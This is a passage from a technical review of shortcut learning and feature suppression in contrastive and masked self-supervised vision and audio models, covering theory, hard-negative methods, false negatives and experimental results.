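Here $x^+$ is the other view of the anchor's image and $x^-$ is a random negative. The first term is zero when both views get the same vector, and the second is lowest when the vectors spread evenly over the unit sphere. Suppose each feature is a point on that sphere, with all points equally likely. An encoder that outputs the value of feature 1 then minimises both terms, since the two views share this value and the values are evenly spread. An encoder that outputs feature 2 does equally well. The first encoder distinguishes feature 1, and the second suppresses it because the two features are independent.

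The proposition relies on the assumption that a single feature can fill the whole output sphere. A colour with ten possible values cannot, because it produces at most ten distinct vectors. In Robinson and colleagues' synthetic images, an encoder that encoded only colour would map about a tenth of the negatives to the same vector as the anchor, and its loss would be well above the minimum. The proposition therefore does not explain their results with colour. The proof also assumes that augmentations leave every feature recoverable and that the encoder can be any function. It constructs an encoder that keeps feature 1 by dropping all the others, but never one that keeps every feature.

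*Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning* (2022) proves the opposite for a model in which each input contains exactly one of the features: minimising the contrastive loss recovers every feature, though not their order. The two results are compatible. In the one-feature model, an encoder that dropped a feature could no longer separate the inputs that contain it from the rest. In the model with ties, every image has a value for every feature, and any one feature is enough to tell images apart. A contrastive loss can therefore force an encoder to learn a feature if some images cannot be identified without it, but not if another feature already distinguishes the same images.

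The correlations between lower loss and worse readout of shape, texture and objects fit this view, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The encoders were trained with different temperatures and different emphasis on hard negatives, but Robinson and colleagues recomputed every loss at a temperature of 0.5, so they compared many encoders on a loss those encoders had not been trained to minimise. The correlations are also between encoders trained in different ways, so they don't show that shape becomes harder to read out from a single encoder as its own loss falls.

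Another of their results is harder to attribute to an optimiser that stopped too soon. With the easiest settings, a linear probe recognised the objects behind the digits less accurately after training than when the network was randomly initialised, so training had made information about the objects less accessible.

### The simplest of the tied solutions

If several encoders have the same loss, something else has to determine which one training finds. Xue and colleagues propose that it is the tendency of gradient descent towards simple solutions, and they take the simplest to be the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, the minimum-norm solution. They analyse a linear encoder, $f(x) = Wx + b$, with the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE that is easier to solve:

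$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

In their model, every image has a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or smooth-haired), one of several irrelevant features, such as a type of background, and some noise.

Suppose one output is a feature with variance $s$ multiplied by a weight $w$, and the feature has the same value in both views. The loss is $-2w^2s + w^4s^2$, which has its minimum of −1 at $w^2 = 1/s$. Every such feature can therefore lower the loss by the same amount, but one that varies little between images needs a larger weight. When there are too few outputs for all the features, any set of features that fills them gives the same loss, and the minimum-norm solution uses the features with the largest variances.

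Theorem 5.1 shows that, for an encoder with $p$ outputs, the minimum-norm solution ignores the class feature completely if that feature's variance is not among the $p$ largest, even though other solutions with the same loss include it. The ranking of variances also contains a constant with a value of 1, because an output that is the same for every image also lowers the loss.

Take an encoder with four outputs and images with three possible types of background. The variances below are invented, and the last column anticipates a loss that also uses labels:

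| Feature | Variance | Squared weight needed | Kept without labels | Kept with class labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background A | 1.5 | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |
| Subclass | 1.2 | 0.83 | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | 1.0 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Background B | 0.8 | 1.25 | Yes | No |
| Class | 0.5 | 2.00 | No | Yes |
| Background C | 0.3 | 3.33 | No | No |

Without labels, the encoder selects four features that need a total squared weight of 3.75. Replacing background B with the class would leave the loss at −4 but raise the total to 4.5, so the encoder learns whether an animal is fluffy but not whether it is a dog. A fifth output would be enough for the encoder to learn the class too.

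Xue and colleagues checked the rule by training a linear encoder with gradient descent. Its weights stopped aligning with the class feature once an irrelevant feature had higher variance. The same tendency also has a benefit, since outputs that depend on the random noise in individual training images give an equally low loss in this model, and the minimum-norm solution avoids them only because the noise has so little variance.

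### When augmentations spare the background

Theorem 5.4 describes a case where adding encoder outputs, the easy remedy suggested by Theorem 5.1, fails. There are so many irrelevant features, such as backgrounds, that almost every training image has its own, and the augmentations leave them intact while slightly perturbing the class and subclass. The minimum-norm solution then does not encode the class, however many outputs the encoder has. This is because the background identifies each image and matches exactly between its views, whereas the class feature matches only approximately.

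Xue and colleagues give the example of digits on colourful photographs, with augmentations that do not distort colour. They say this is why doubling the feature dimensions did not help SimCLR recognise the digits. Li, Fan and colleagues had taken the same result as a sign of local minima, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that any perturbation of the class feature, however slight, removes it completely. Finite training reaches only an approximate minimum, so a real encoder would more plausibly lose the class gradually as the perturbation grew. In practice, augmentations should disrupt the features that identify images too easily and preserve those that matter for later tasks. The benefit of colour distortion for SimCLR fits this, but choosing such augmentations requires some idea of the later tasks.

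### Wider networks and added labels

To test the effect of output size in deep networks, Xue and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders of different widths on CIFAR images with random bits in extra channels, two bits for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100. In the CIFAR-10 results, "class" must mean animal or vehicle and "subclass" one of the ten categories. Their appendix reverses these definitions, but the subclass accuracy of 34.4% would then be worse than guessing between two options.

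| Width (filters in first block) | CIFAR-10 class (%) | CIFAR-10 subclass (%) | CIFAR-100 class (%) | CIFAR-100 subclass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.7 | 34.4 | 23.5 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 96.8 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 34.1 |
| 128 | 97.7 | 76.7 | 57.4 | 38.5 |

These gains are in the direction the theorem predicts, but they overstate the effect of output size because the wider networks have more filters in every layer. In a second test, only the last block of the narrowest network was widened, by a factor of 16, to match the number of outputs of the network of width 64. CIFAR-10 subclass accuracy rose from 34.4% to 58.1%, compared with 72.0% when all the layers were wider. Output size therefore accounts for at most 24 of the 38 points gained between widths 4 and 64. Some of those 24 points may also have nothing to do with suppression, since a larger network would probably do better on ordinary CIFAR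 images as well. The experiment lacks a control with the same widths but without the random bits. This control is especially important here because two bits rule out only three quarters of the negatives, so the network still needs other features to rule out the rest.

The same theory predicts that adding a supervised contrastive loss will make the encoder keep the class. The joint loss is $\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + (1-\beta)\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsup}}$. The labels break the tie, because outputs that encode the class or the constant now lower the loss more than any others. The remaining outputs encode the other features with the largest variances. In the example, these are background A and the subclass, so the encoder keeps the subclass as well. Theorem 6.1 gives conditions under which the joint loss preserves both class and subclass, although each loss alone would drop one of them.

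On MNIST with random bits, the joint loss raised digit accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%. Labels for the digits would be expected to help with recognising digits, so CIFAR-100 with one random bit is a better test:

| Loss | Class accuracy (%) | Subclass accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 61.1 | 28.1 |
| Unsupervised | 52.3 | 34.1 |
| Joint ($\beta = 0.8$) | 63.9 | 35.7 |

The joint loss outperformed each of its component losses on both measures, although it beat the unsupervised loss on subclasses by only 1.6 points. It can't remedy shortcuts in purely self-supervised training because it requires labels.

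### From linear encoders to deep networks

The tie and the tendency towards simple solutions are compatible, because the tie explains why more than one solution is available and the tendency explains how training settles on one. Training could also get stuck. These explanations differ on whether a better optimiser would help. One test would be to take an encoder that already represents both features and continue training it with InfoNCE alone. If the encoder kept the harder feature, the difficulty would be in learning to represent both features in the first place. Training itself would be removing the harder feature if it faded.

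Xue and colleagues observed such fading with the supervised contrastive loss. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 using only 20 broad labels and tracked how accurately its features predicted the 100 finer ones. Accuracy on the finer labels rose for about 200 epochs and then fell to a low level, while accuracy on the broad labels never dropped. The network had therefore learned the finer distinctions and then lost them, rather than getting stuck before it learned them. But the supervised loss is lowest when all training images with the same label share one vector, so the loss itself pushes the network to discard the finer distinctions, at least for those images. Unsupervised InfoNCE doesn't require this, so the result may not carry over to it.

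The linear theory differs from ordinary contrastive training in several ways. With the spectral loss, each newly filled output lowers the loss by the same amount, so a simple feature never uses up most of the available gain, whereas a 10-bit code can with InfoNCE. Theorem 5.1 therefore describes a shortage of outputs but leaves out the effect of easy negatives. InfoNCE also normally uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so shrinking all the weights of a linear encoder leaves the loss unchanged and no minimum-norm solution exists. It is also unknown whether gradient descent tends towards the minimum-norm solution even in the simpler matrix problem to which the spectral loss reduces. Xue and colleagues cite evidence that it does under certain conditions, but also work suggesting that deeper networks tend towards low-rank solutions instead.

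Unlike counting bits, ranking by variance still distinguishes between two competing digits of different sizes. A linear encoder would rank the larger digit first because it has more variance, although with enough outputs it should keep both.

Theories from 2026 suggest that how fast a network learns may matter as much as the final solution. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) studies supervised networks through the neural tangent kernel, an approximation whose eigenvalues determine how fast a network learns different patterns. Shortcut features correspond to large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They can still dominate its decisions when the margin (the distance between the examples and the decision boundary) is controlled, so a bias towards large margins cannot be the only cause. In contrastive learning, a feature that is learned quickly could also make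 most negatives easy to distinguish before slower features have developed.

*Whence the Voice?* (2026) describes a similar competition in a contrastive model that locates two sound sources in a video. The source whose sound and image are more similar at the start takes over, and a thresholding step then cuts off the gradient for the other. The paper calls this an instance of the simplicity bias that Xue and colleagues identified. However, the outcome here depends on the starting point, unlike the minimum-norm solution.

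Two other accounts apply only to supervised learning so far. One of them, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026), treats learning as compression, so a complex feature is worth adopting only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. More training data can therefore move a network from a simple shortcut to a complex feature. If the same rule held for InfoNCE, a complex feature would shorten the description of the data very little once a short code already identified nearly every image.

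Li, Gai and Zhang conclude that full-batch gradient descent favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours core features. Contrastive pretraining uses random batches, but this result gives little reason to expect it to avoid shortcuts, because a code unique to each image matches the pretext labels exactly and would itself count as a core feature.

These explanations all consider the loss together with the pairs of images that go into it. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) interprets InfoNCE with infinitely many negatives as matching two distributions, the one that generates positives for an anchor and the one that the encoder's similarities imply. Under this interpretation, changing how the pairs are sampled changes what the encoder has to match. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio embeddings, goes further and argues that the composition of a batch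 determines which attribute a model learns, not just how efficiently it learns.

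## Harder negatives and what they trade away

The direct remedy for easy negatives is to use harder ones. An encoder that tells images apart by colour will fail to separate an anchor from negatives of the same colour, so training on those negatives should push it towards shape or texture. Without labels, hard negatives are mainly identified using the encoder's own vectors. A negative whose vector is close to the anchor's may differ from it in a feature the encoder has not yet learned. But it may also show the same kind of object, in which case the two vectors should be close.

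### Temperature

InfoNCE already favours hard negatives, and the temperature sets how strongly. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out how the loss divides its push among the negatives. If negative $k$ has cosine similarity $s_k$ to the anchor, the share that goes to negative $j$ is

$$r_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

where the sum covers only the negatives, so the shares add up to 1. The table below applies this formula to three negatives with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The last column gives the linear-probe accuracy that Wang and Liu measured after training at each temperature on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

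| Temperature | Share at similarity 0.6 (%) | Share at 0.3 (%) | Share at 0 (%) | ImageNet-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 98.6 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 71.5 |
| 0.3 | 66.5 | 24.5 | 9.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.7 | 48.2 | 31.4 | 20.4 | 69.0 |
| 1.0 | 43.7 | 32.4 | 24.0 | 63.6 |

Accuracy was highest at a temperature of 0.3 and fell at lower and higher values. Wang and Liu also tested the two extremes. An infinite temperature weights all negatives equally, and accuracy was only 48.1%. As the temperature approaches zero, only the hardest negative counts, and the encoder learned nothing useful.

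Another of their experiments separates the effect of hard negatives from the form of the InfoNCE loss. They kept the equal shares but used only the 4,095 negatives nearest to each anchor, which raised accuracy from 48.1% to 74.3%. Choosing hard negatives directly worked almost as well as tuning the temperature. Combining this selection with a temperature of 0.07 gave 68.3%, less than the low temperature alone, so negatives can also be too hard.

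### Reweighting, mixing and clustering

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, added a separate control, the hardness parameter $\beta$. Let $u(x^-)$ be the similarity between the anchor and a negative after scaling by the temperature, and let $p$ be the ordinary distribution of images. Their method aims to draw negatives from

$$q_\beta(x^-) \propto e^{\beta u(x^-)}\, p(x^-)$$

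With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary sampling, and larger values favour negatives close to the anchor. Drawing a new batch for every anchor would be slow, so the method uses importance sampling, which keeps the ordinary batch of $N$ negatives and changes their weights. It multiplies the term $e^{u_i}$ of negative $i$ in the InfoNCE denominator by

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta u_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{\beta u_j}}$$

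The product is proportional to $e^{(1+\beta)u_i}$. At $\beta = 1$, the negatives therefore contribute to the denominator in the same proportions as they would at half the temperature, while the positive pair keeps its original scale. In the example with three negatives at a temperature of 0.3, the hardest negative's share of the negatives' total rises from 66.5% to 86.7%.

With 510 negatives per anchor, the method beat SimCLR's accuracy by 7.3 points on STL10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100. On tinyImageNet, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.0%. On CIFAR-10, it improved slightly with few negatives and not at all with many. In these tests the method also corrected for false negatives, which accounts for part of the improvement.

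Kalantidis, Sariyildiz and colleagues (2020), in *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning*, started from momentum contrast. They found that fewer and fewer of its roughly 16,000 stored negatives contributed noticeably to the loss as training went on. Their method, MoCHi, creates new ones by mixing vectors. It takes the negatives closest to the anchor, for instance the nearest 1,024, and combines them with one another or with the anchor's own vector $q$:

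$$h = \frac{\alpha n_i + (1-\alpha) n_j}{\lVert \alpha n_i + (1-\alpha) n_j \rVert}, \qquad h' = \frac{\gamma q + (1-\gamma) n_j}{\lVert \gamma q + (1-\gamma) n_j \rVert}$$

Here $n_i$ and $n_j$ are two of the hard negatives, $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Suppose two negatives each have similarity 0.6 to the anchor and 0.5 to each other. Mixing them equally gives a vector with similarity 0.69 to the anchor, higher than either negative alone. Mixing one of them with the anchor at $\gamma = 0.4$ gives a similarity of 0.85.

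MoCHi raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 78.0% to 79.0%. On the full ImageNet it brought no clear gain. Accuracy after 200 epochs ranged from 66.9% to 68.0% depending on the settings, compared with 67.9% without MoCHi. The setting that scored 66.9% was the best for detecting objects in PASCAL VOC, raising average precision from 56.8 to 57.5. Kalantidis and colleagues suspect that training on hard negatives from ImageNet puts an ImageNet classifier at a disadvantage. MoCHi is also limited as a remedy for shortcuts because it makes negatives by mixing existing vectors. If those vectors contain nothing about shape, mixing them cannot produce a negative that differs from the anchor only in shape.

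Clustering gives more direct control over which features the negatives share. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, first train an encoder in the ordinary way and group its vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They then train again using only negatives from the anchor's own cluster:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i = c]\, e^{s(z,z_i^-)/\tau}}$$

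The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c_i = c]$ is 1 if negative $i$ has the anchor's cluster label and 0 otherwise. If the first encoder grouped images by colour, the negatives now share the anchor's colour, and the second encoder has to distinguish them by another feature. Further rounds divide the clusters again, until they are too small to fill a batch. With 50,000 images and batches of 256, at most 195 clusters can each fill a batch, which allows three rounds of division into five clusters.

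Zhang and colleagues tested this on images that combine a CIFAR-10 photograph with an MNIST digit in a fourth channel. At a temperature of 0.25, SimCLR's features classified 99% of the digits but only 10% of the photographs, no better than guessing. With cluster negatives and the vectors from all rounds joined together, accuracy on the photographs rose to 87%. However, the new negatives changed which feature an encoder learned without getting one encoder to learn both. In a run with two clusters per round, the encoders mainly learned the digits up to round 4, then abruptly switched to the photographs at round 5, and accuracy on the digits dropped.

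### Colour against shape and texture

Robinson and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2021 on Trifeature, the synthetic images from their comparison of 33 encoders. They varied either the temperature or $\beta$ and fitted a linear probe for each feature. With easy discrimination, meaning a high temperature or a small $\beta$, the encoder represented colour well and shape and texture poorly. Hard discrimination reversed this. Colour was already easy to read from a randomly initialised network, so training with hard discrimination left the encoder representing colour worse than it had before training.

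The exchange does not occur at every setting. Zhang and colleagues trained SimCLR on Trifeature at three temperatures and obtained the following linear-probe accuracies:

| Temperature | Colour (%) | Texture (%) | Shape (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 91 | 66 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 99 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 92 | 44 |

Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.25 nearly doubled accuracy on shape without reducing accuracy on colour. Lowering it further made shape and texture worse but still did not harm colour. These results agree with Robinson and colleagues' finding that easy discrimination is bad for shape, but not with the idea that harder discrimination must make colour worse. Accuracy on colour might still fall at temperatures below 0.1, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. A moderate temperature may recover much of the suppressed feature without making other features worse.

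Proposition 2 in the 2021 paper explains why there should be an exchange at all. Let $S$ be a set of features, such as colour, and suppose that every negative has the same values of those features as the anchor. The values may differ from one anchor to the next. With infinitely many negatives the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_S(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\!\left[ e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau} \;\middle|\; z_S^- = z_S \right]$$

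where $z_S$ and $z_S^-$ are the values of $S$ in the anchor and the negative. The proposition states that every encoder that minimises this loss suppresses $S$ completely.

Colour makes the proof easiest to follow. A red anchor is compared only with red negatives, so the loss is lowest when the red images spread evenly over the whole output sphere. The same is true of the blue images. The loss never compares a red image with a blue one, so the two groups can overlap, and they must overlap if each is to cover the whole sphere. Each point on the sphere is then equally likely to represent either colour, so an image's position gives no information about its colour. Separating the colours would confine each to part of the sphere and raise the loss, so the encoder has a reason to discard colour as well as no reason to learn it.

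Like Proposition 1, the result assumes features that can fill the sphere. The proof needs this only of the features that still vary, so the constant one could have just ten values, as colour does in Trifeature. A more important condition is that every negative shares $S$. Reweighting and low temperatures leave some influence to negatives that don't share $S$, and colour still helps to reject those. In the example with three negatives, the two easier ones contribute a third of the push at a temperature of 0.3 but only 1.4% at 0.07. The proposition therefore describes a limit that training approaches as it puts more weight on hard negatives. Cluster negatives and the same-video negatives of Gulati and Nemenman come closest to meeting the condition. For same-video negatives, the proposition predicts that an encoder will discard whatever stays constant within a video.

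A training set would therefore need some negatives that share the anchor's colour and some that do not. Robinson and colleagues instead used implicit feature modification, which perturbs the vectors inside the loss and trains on the original and perturbed versions together.

### False negatives

The most serious objection to hard negatives is that many of them may be false negatives, which belong to the same class as the anchor. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, a tenth of randomly drawn negatives belong to the anchor's class, and with 100 classes a hundredth do. Sampling by similarity raises this proportion, and the problem grows during training because a better encoder places members of a class closer together. Wang and Liu attribute the harm from low temperatures to this problem. A low temperature spreads the vectors out evenly, which makes images easier to separate but also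 breaks up groups that belong together. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) responds to the same conflict by adapting the temperature during training.

To measure how much false negatives reduce accuracy, Kalantidis and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to remove every negative from the anchor's class, changing nothing else. On ImageNet-100, this raised the accuracy of momentum contrast from 78.0% to 81.8%, almost four times the gain from MoCHi. Combining the two methods gave 82.5%, and a fully supervised network reached 86.2%. This suggests that, on this dataset, removing false negatives helps more than making true negatives harder.

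Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, tried to make the correction without labels. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a random image has the anchor's class. The distribution of all images is then a mixture of images from the anchor's class, $p^+$, and images from other classes, $p^-$:

$$p = \pi\, p^+ + (1-\pi)\, p^-$$

Rearranging this gives the average over true negatives in terms of two averages that an experimenter can estimate. The average over all images comes from the ordinary negatives. For the average over the anchor's class, the method substitutes the positive, since a second view of the anchor certainly belongs to it. With one positive and scaled similarities $u^+$ and $u_i$, the estimate is

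$$g = \max\left\{ \frac{1}{1-\pi}\left( \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{u_i} - \pi\, e^{u^+} \right),\; e^{-1/\tau} \right\}$$

and $Ng$ replaces the sum over negatives in InfoNCE. The lower limit $e^{-1/\tau}$ prevents the logarithm of a negative number.

Suppose there are ten negatives and the temperature is 0.5. Nine are true negatives with similarity 0 to the anchor, and one is a false negative with similarity 0.8. The positive has similarity 0.9, and $\pi = 0.1$. The average of $e^{u_i}$ is 1.40, compared with 1.00 for the nine true negatives alone. The corrected estimate is 0.88. The correction subtracts too much because the positive is closer to the anchor than the false negative is. This is probably common when the positive is another crop of the same photograph.

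The correction also does not identify the false negative. In the example, that negative still receives 35% of the total push, because the formula rescales all the negatives equally. The correction only changes their balance with the positive, which now pulls harder on the anchor. This can compensate for false negatives on average, but the loss still pushes the anchor away from particular images of its own class.

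Chuang and colleagues report a gain of 4.26 points over SimCLR on STL10. On ImageNet-100, with a different contrastive baseline, accuracy rose from 73.58% to 74.6%. This gain of about one point is small next to the 3.8 points that labels made possible in the experiments of Kalantidis and colleagues, although the baselines differ. The correction needs a value for $\pi$, which is unknown without labels, and uses the same value for every image. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) replaces this constant with a class probability that depends on the anchor, since a common subject produces more false negatives than a rare one.

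Robinson and colleagues (2020) found that hard sampling and debiasing each improved on SimCLR by a similar amount on STL10, and that combining them gave the highest accuracy. They also found that a large $\beta$ reduced accuracy in ordinary training. When they used labels to draw positives from the anchor's true class, accuracy instead rose with $\beta$ until it levelled off. They infer that a large $\beta$ is harmful because the correction for false negatives is imperfect. The experiment supports this, but the result could also arise because positives from different photographs rule out shortcuts such as a shared background.

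These gains in accuracy don't directly show that an encoder has stopped relying on a shortcut, because hard negatives also speed up training. On STL10, the 2020 method took 60 epochs to match SimCLR's performance after 400. An encoder that learns the same features faster will score higher after a fixed number of epochs. Showing that an encoder has learned different features requires separate probes, as in the Trifeature experiments.

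Even a perfect correction would have a drawback, because whether a negative is false depends on the downstream task. Two photographs of different spaniels are a false negative pair for a breed classifier but a true negative pair for a system that recognises individual dogs. The 2020 paper considers the ideal case, in which positives come from the anchor's class, there are no false negatives and $\beta$ tends to infinity. It proves that the best encoder then gives all images of a class the same vector and places the classes as far apart as possible. This class collapse is ideal for identifying the classes, but it removes everything that distinguishes one spaniel from another.

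### Captions as negatives

Models that link images with text use the same kind of loss. An image and its caption form a positive pair, and the captions of other images are the negatives. The best-known of these models is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on image–caption pairs from the internet. Captions make it easier to add a shortcut deliberately and to control which features a negative shares with the anchor.

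Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, planted a shortcut by giving each image an identifying number. They overlaid the number on the image in MNIST digits and appended it to each of the image's captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch on two standard collections of captioned photographs. They tested whether the models could find the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption.

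With numbers in the test data, both models scored perfectly. Without them, VSE++ scored zero, and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning. Numbers on only the images or only the captions did little or no harm, so they had not obscured the pictures or the text. The damage came from matching numbers on an image and its caption, which made everything else unnecessary for pairing them. When several images could share a number, performance without the numbers fell further as more bits were used, as one would expect from the bit count for InfoNCE.

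Selecting harder negatives from such a dataset would probably not help. If every image has its own number, no negative shares the anchor's number, so a model that reads the numbers can reject every negative, however similar the scenes are. Hard sampling can counter a shortcut only if the data contain different images with the same value of the shortcut feature. Bleeker and colleagues tried two other remedies: implicit feature modification, and requiring the model to reconstruct a separate language model's representation of the caption. Both reduced the damage, but neither restored the performance of models trained without the numbers.

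Zhang and colleagues applied their cluster negatives to CLIP, using ordinary captions. They fine-tuned part of its image encoder on about 12 million image–text pairs and tested it on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP tends to confuse despite visible differences. After the first round, the larger of two models rose from 20.0% to 29.6% in average accuracy but fell from 26.7% to 13.3% on the orientation and direction of objects. This drop is consistent with the model losing some features as it gains others, but the benchmark has few questions of each kind. The comparison also lacks a model given the same extra training with ordinary negatives, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the clusters.

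Experimenters can also write hard negatives themselves. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words, and What to Do About It?*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) found that vision-language models often ignored word order and confused captions like "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". An ordinary batch seldom contains both, so a model can usually find the right caption from the objects alone. They fine-tuned CLIP using captions with swapped words as extra negatives. The resulting model, NegCLIP, did much better on their tests of word order and of relations between objects.

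But swapping words can introduce a new shortcut. If "a dog on a sofa" becomes "a sofa on a dog", a model can spot the odd caption without the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that, on existing benchmarks, language models that never saw the image could outperform leading image–text models at choosing the correct caption. Hsieh and colleagues built a new benchmark by having a language model write fluent, plausible negatives and then filtering out the remaining giveaways. On this benchmark, methods such as NegCLIP improved on ordinary CLIP by much less than earlier tests had suggested.

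The same weakness can affect training. When the negatives are captions with swapped words, a text encoder can lower the loss by moving all odd sentences away from all images, without checking them against any image. These negatives are hard at first because they mention the right objects, but they become easy once the encoder learns to detect clumsy wording. A useful hard negative has to resemble the true caption in plausibility and style as well as vocabulary.

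### Speech, keywords and emotion

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) tested whether such details of a corpus determine what a model learns, using a model that matches sounds with captions. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data, including about 150,000 clips of single spoken words, raised the model's accuracy at recognising keywords from 13.3% to 89.4% but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion in speech from 34.8% to 21.1%.

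The study then fine-tuned this model on two collections. One was CREMA-D, in which 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions. The other consisted of clips drawn from general audio collections, all with captions that mention a vocal emotion or a sound such as laughter. The model passed through each collection about 2.6 times:

| Fine-tuning data | Clips | Keywords (%) | Emotion (%) |
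|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4 | 21.1 |
| CREMA-D | 7,442 | 84.5 | 50.8 |
| Clips with emotion in the caption | 29,428 | 92.9 | 21.0 |

Training on four times as many clips, each with a relevant caption, had no effect on emotion recognition. The proposed reason is that the captions also describe different scenes. The model can distinguish a man yelling near ducks from a woman laughing on a train by the ducks and the train, without using tone of voice. In CREMA-D, however, the sentences repeat, and emotion is often what distinguishes one caption from another.

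To test this explanation, the study changed how it used the larger collection without changing the audio. It first filled each batch with clips whose captions described similar scenes, which is the simplest form of hard-negative selection. Emotion accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 23.1% for random batches. The captions were more alike, but almost all were still distinct, so small differences between scenes were enough to tell them apart.

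The second change replaced the 25,392 different captions with 16 that described only the emotion in the voice. Over three runs each, average emotion accuracy rose from 22.1% with the original captions to 31.0%, while keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%. The model learned more about emotion even though 98% of clips now had false negatives, because they shared their exact caption with another clip in the batch. A model can therefore learn a particular feature despite many false negatives, provided that the remaining negatives differ in that feature.

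Grouping by scene, which failed, is a better test of the role of negatives than the new captions, because it left the captions unchanged. The new captions also alter the positives, and a caption that mentions only emotion directly trains the model to pick out emotion. The paper acknowledges that this resembles training on emotion labels. The main emotion test also resembles CREMA-D, in which actors speak fixed sentences. On a second test, with improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20.4% to 22.3%.

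## How neighbouring patches give away the answer in masked reconstruction

Masked image modelling also allows a shortcut, though it uses no negatives. Nearby pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can fill a small hole in a sky or a coat by continuing the surrounding colours, without recognising the sky or the coat. He and colleagues gave this as a reason why vision models had learned so much less from filling in hidden pixels than language models had from filling in hidden words. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also warned in *SimMIM*, which presents a masked model similar to MAE, that a network could copy close pixels instead of reasoning about the scene.

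### Interpolating across a gap

How well copying works depends on the distance to the nearest visible pixel. Take a single row of pixels in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.95 and pixels $d$ apart have a correlation of $0.95^d$. Suppose the nearest visible pixels lie at distance $k$ on either side of a hidden one. Each correlates with it at $0.95^k$, and they correlate with each other at $r = 0.95^{2k}$. The best linear prediction gives both the same weight, $0.95^k/(1+r)$, and explains

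$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

of the hidden pixel's variance. That is 95% at $k=1$, 61% at $k=8$ and 32% at $k=16$. More distant pixels add nothing in this model. At $k=1$ the prediction is almost exactly the average of the two neighbours, while at $k=16$ each neighbour has a weight of only 0.37, so the prediction moves towards the average colour of all images.

A masked model hides whole patches, whose pixels lie at different distances from the edge. For a pixel at distance $a$ from one side of the gap and $b$ from the other, the explained share is

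$$\frac{q^a + q^b - 2q^{a+b}}{1 - q^{a+b}}, \qquad q = 0.95^2$$

Averaged over the gap, this is 83% for a gap of 8 pixels, 71% for 16 pixels (the width of MAE's patches), 51% for 32 and 29% for 64.

In a real image, interpolation turns the sharp edge between a coat and the sky into a gradual blend, because correlations alone do not determine where in the gap the edge falls. Texture can make reconstruction easier than in this row. The correlation between bricks in a wall rises and falls with distance, so a network can continue the pattern across a wide gap without learning to recognise walls. A second dimension also helps. If correlation depends on straight-line distance in the same way, four visible pixels at distance 8 explain 69% of the variance instead of 61%, and at distance 16 they explain 43% instead of 32%.

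The explained share also measures only variance. A generic smoothness rule mostly restores gradual changes in colour and brightness, and what it misses may include the outline that identifies the object. The missed detail still counts towards the squared error, so interpolation cannot eliminate the loss, whereas a 10-bit code nearly can with InfoNCE. Interpolation is a shortcut in the pretext-relative sense only if it makes the encoder learn less about objects.

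Cao, Xu and Clifton (2022), in *How to Understand Masked Autoencoders*, dispute that MAE merely fills in a patch from its neighbours. MAE's networks use attention, which updates each patch's vector with a weighted average over all the patches. They prove that the decoder's vector for a hidden patch is approximately a weighted combination of the vectors of all visible patches. This shows that distant patches can contribute, but not how much they do, because the proof does not determine the weights. A network could still put nearly all the weight on adjacent patches.

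### The mask ratio

Hiding more patches widens the gaps between visible ones. In a long row of 16-pixel patches hidden independently with probability $m$, a hidden patch belongs to a run of exactly $g$ hidden patches with probability $g\,m^{g-1}(1-m)^2$. The second column below averages the explained share over these runs. The other columns are results from He et al. on ImageNet with a ViT-Large encoder.

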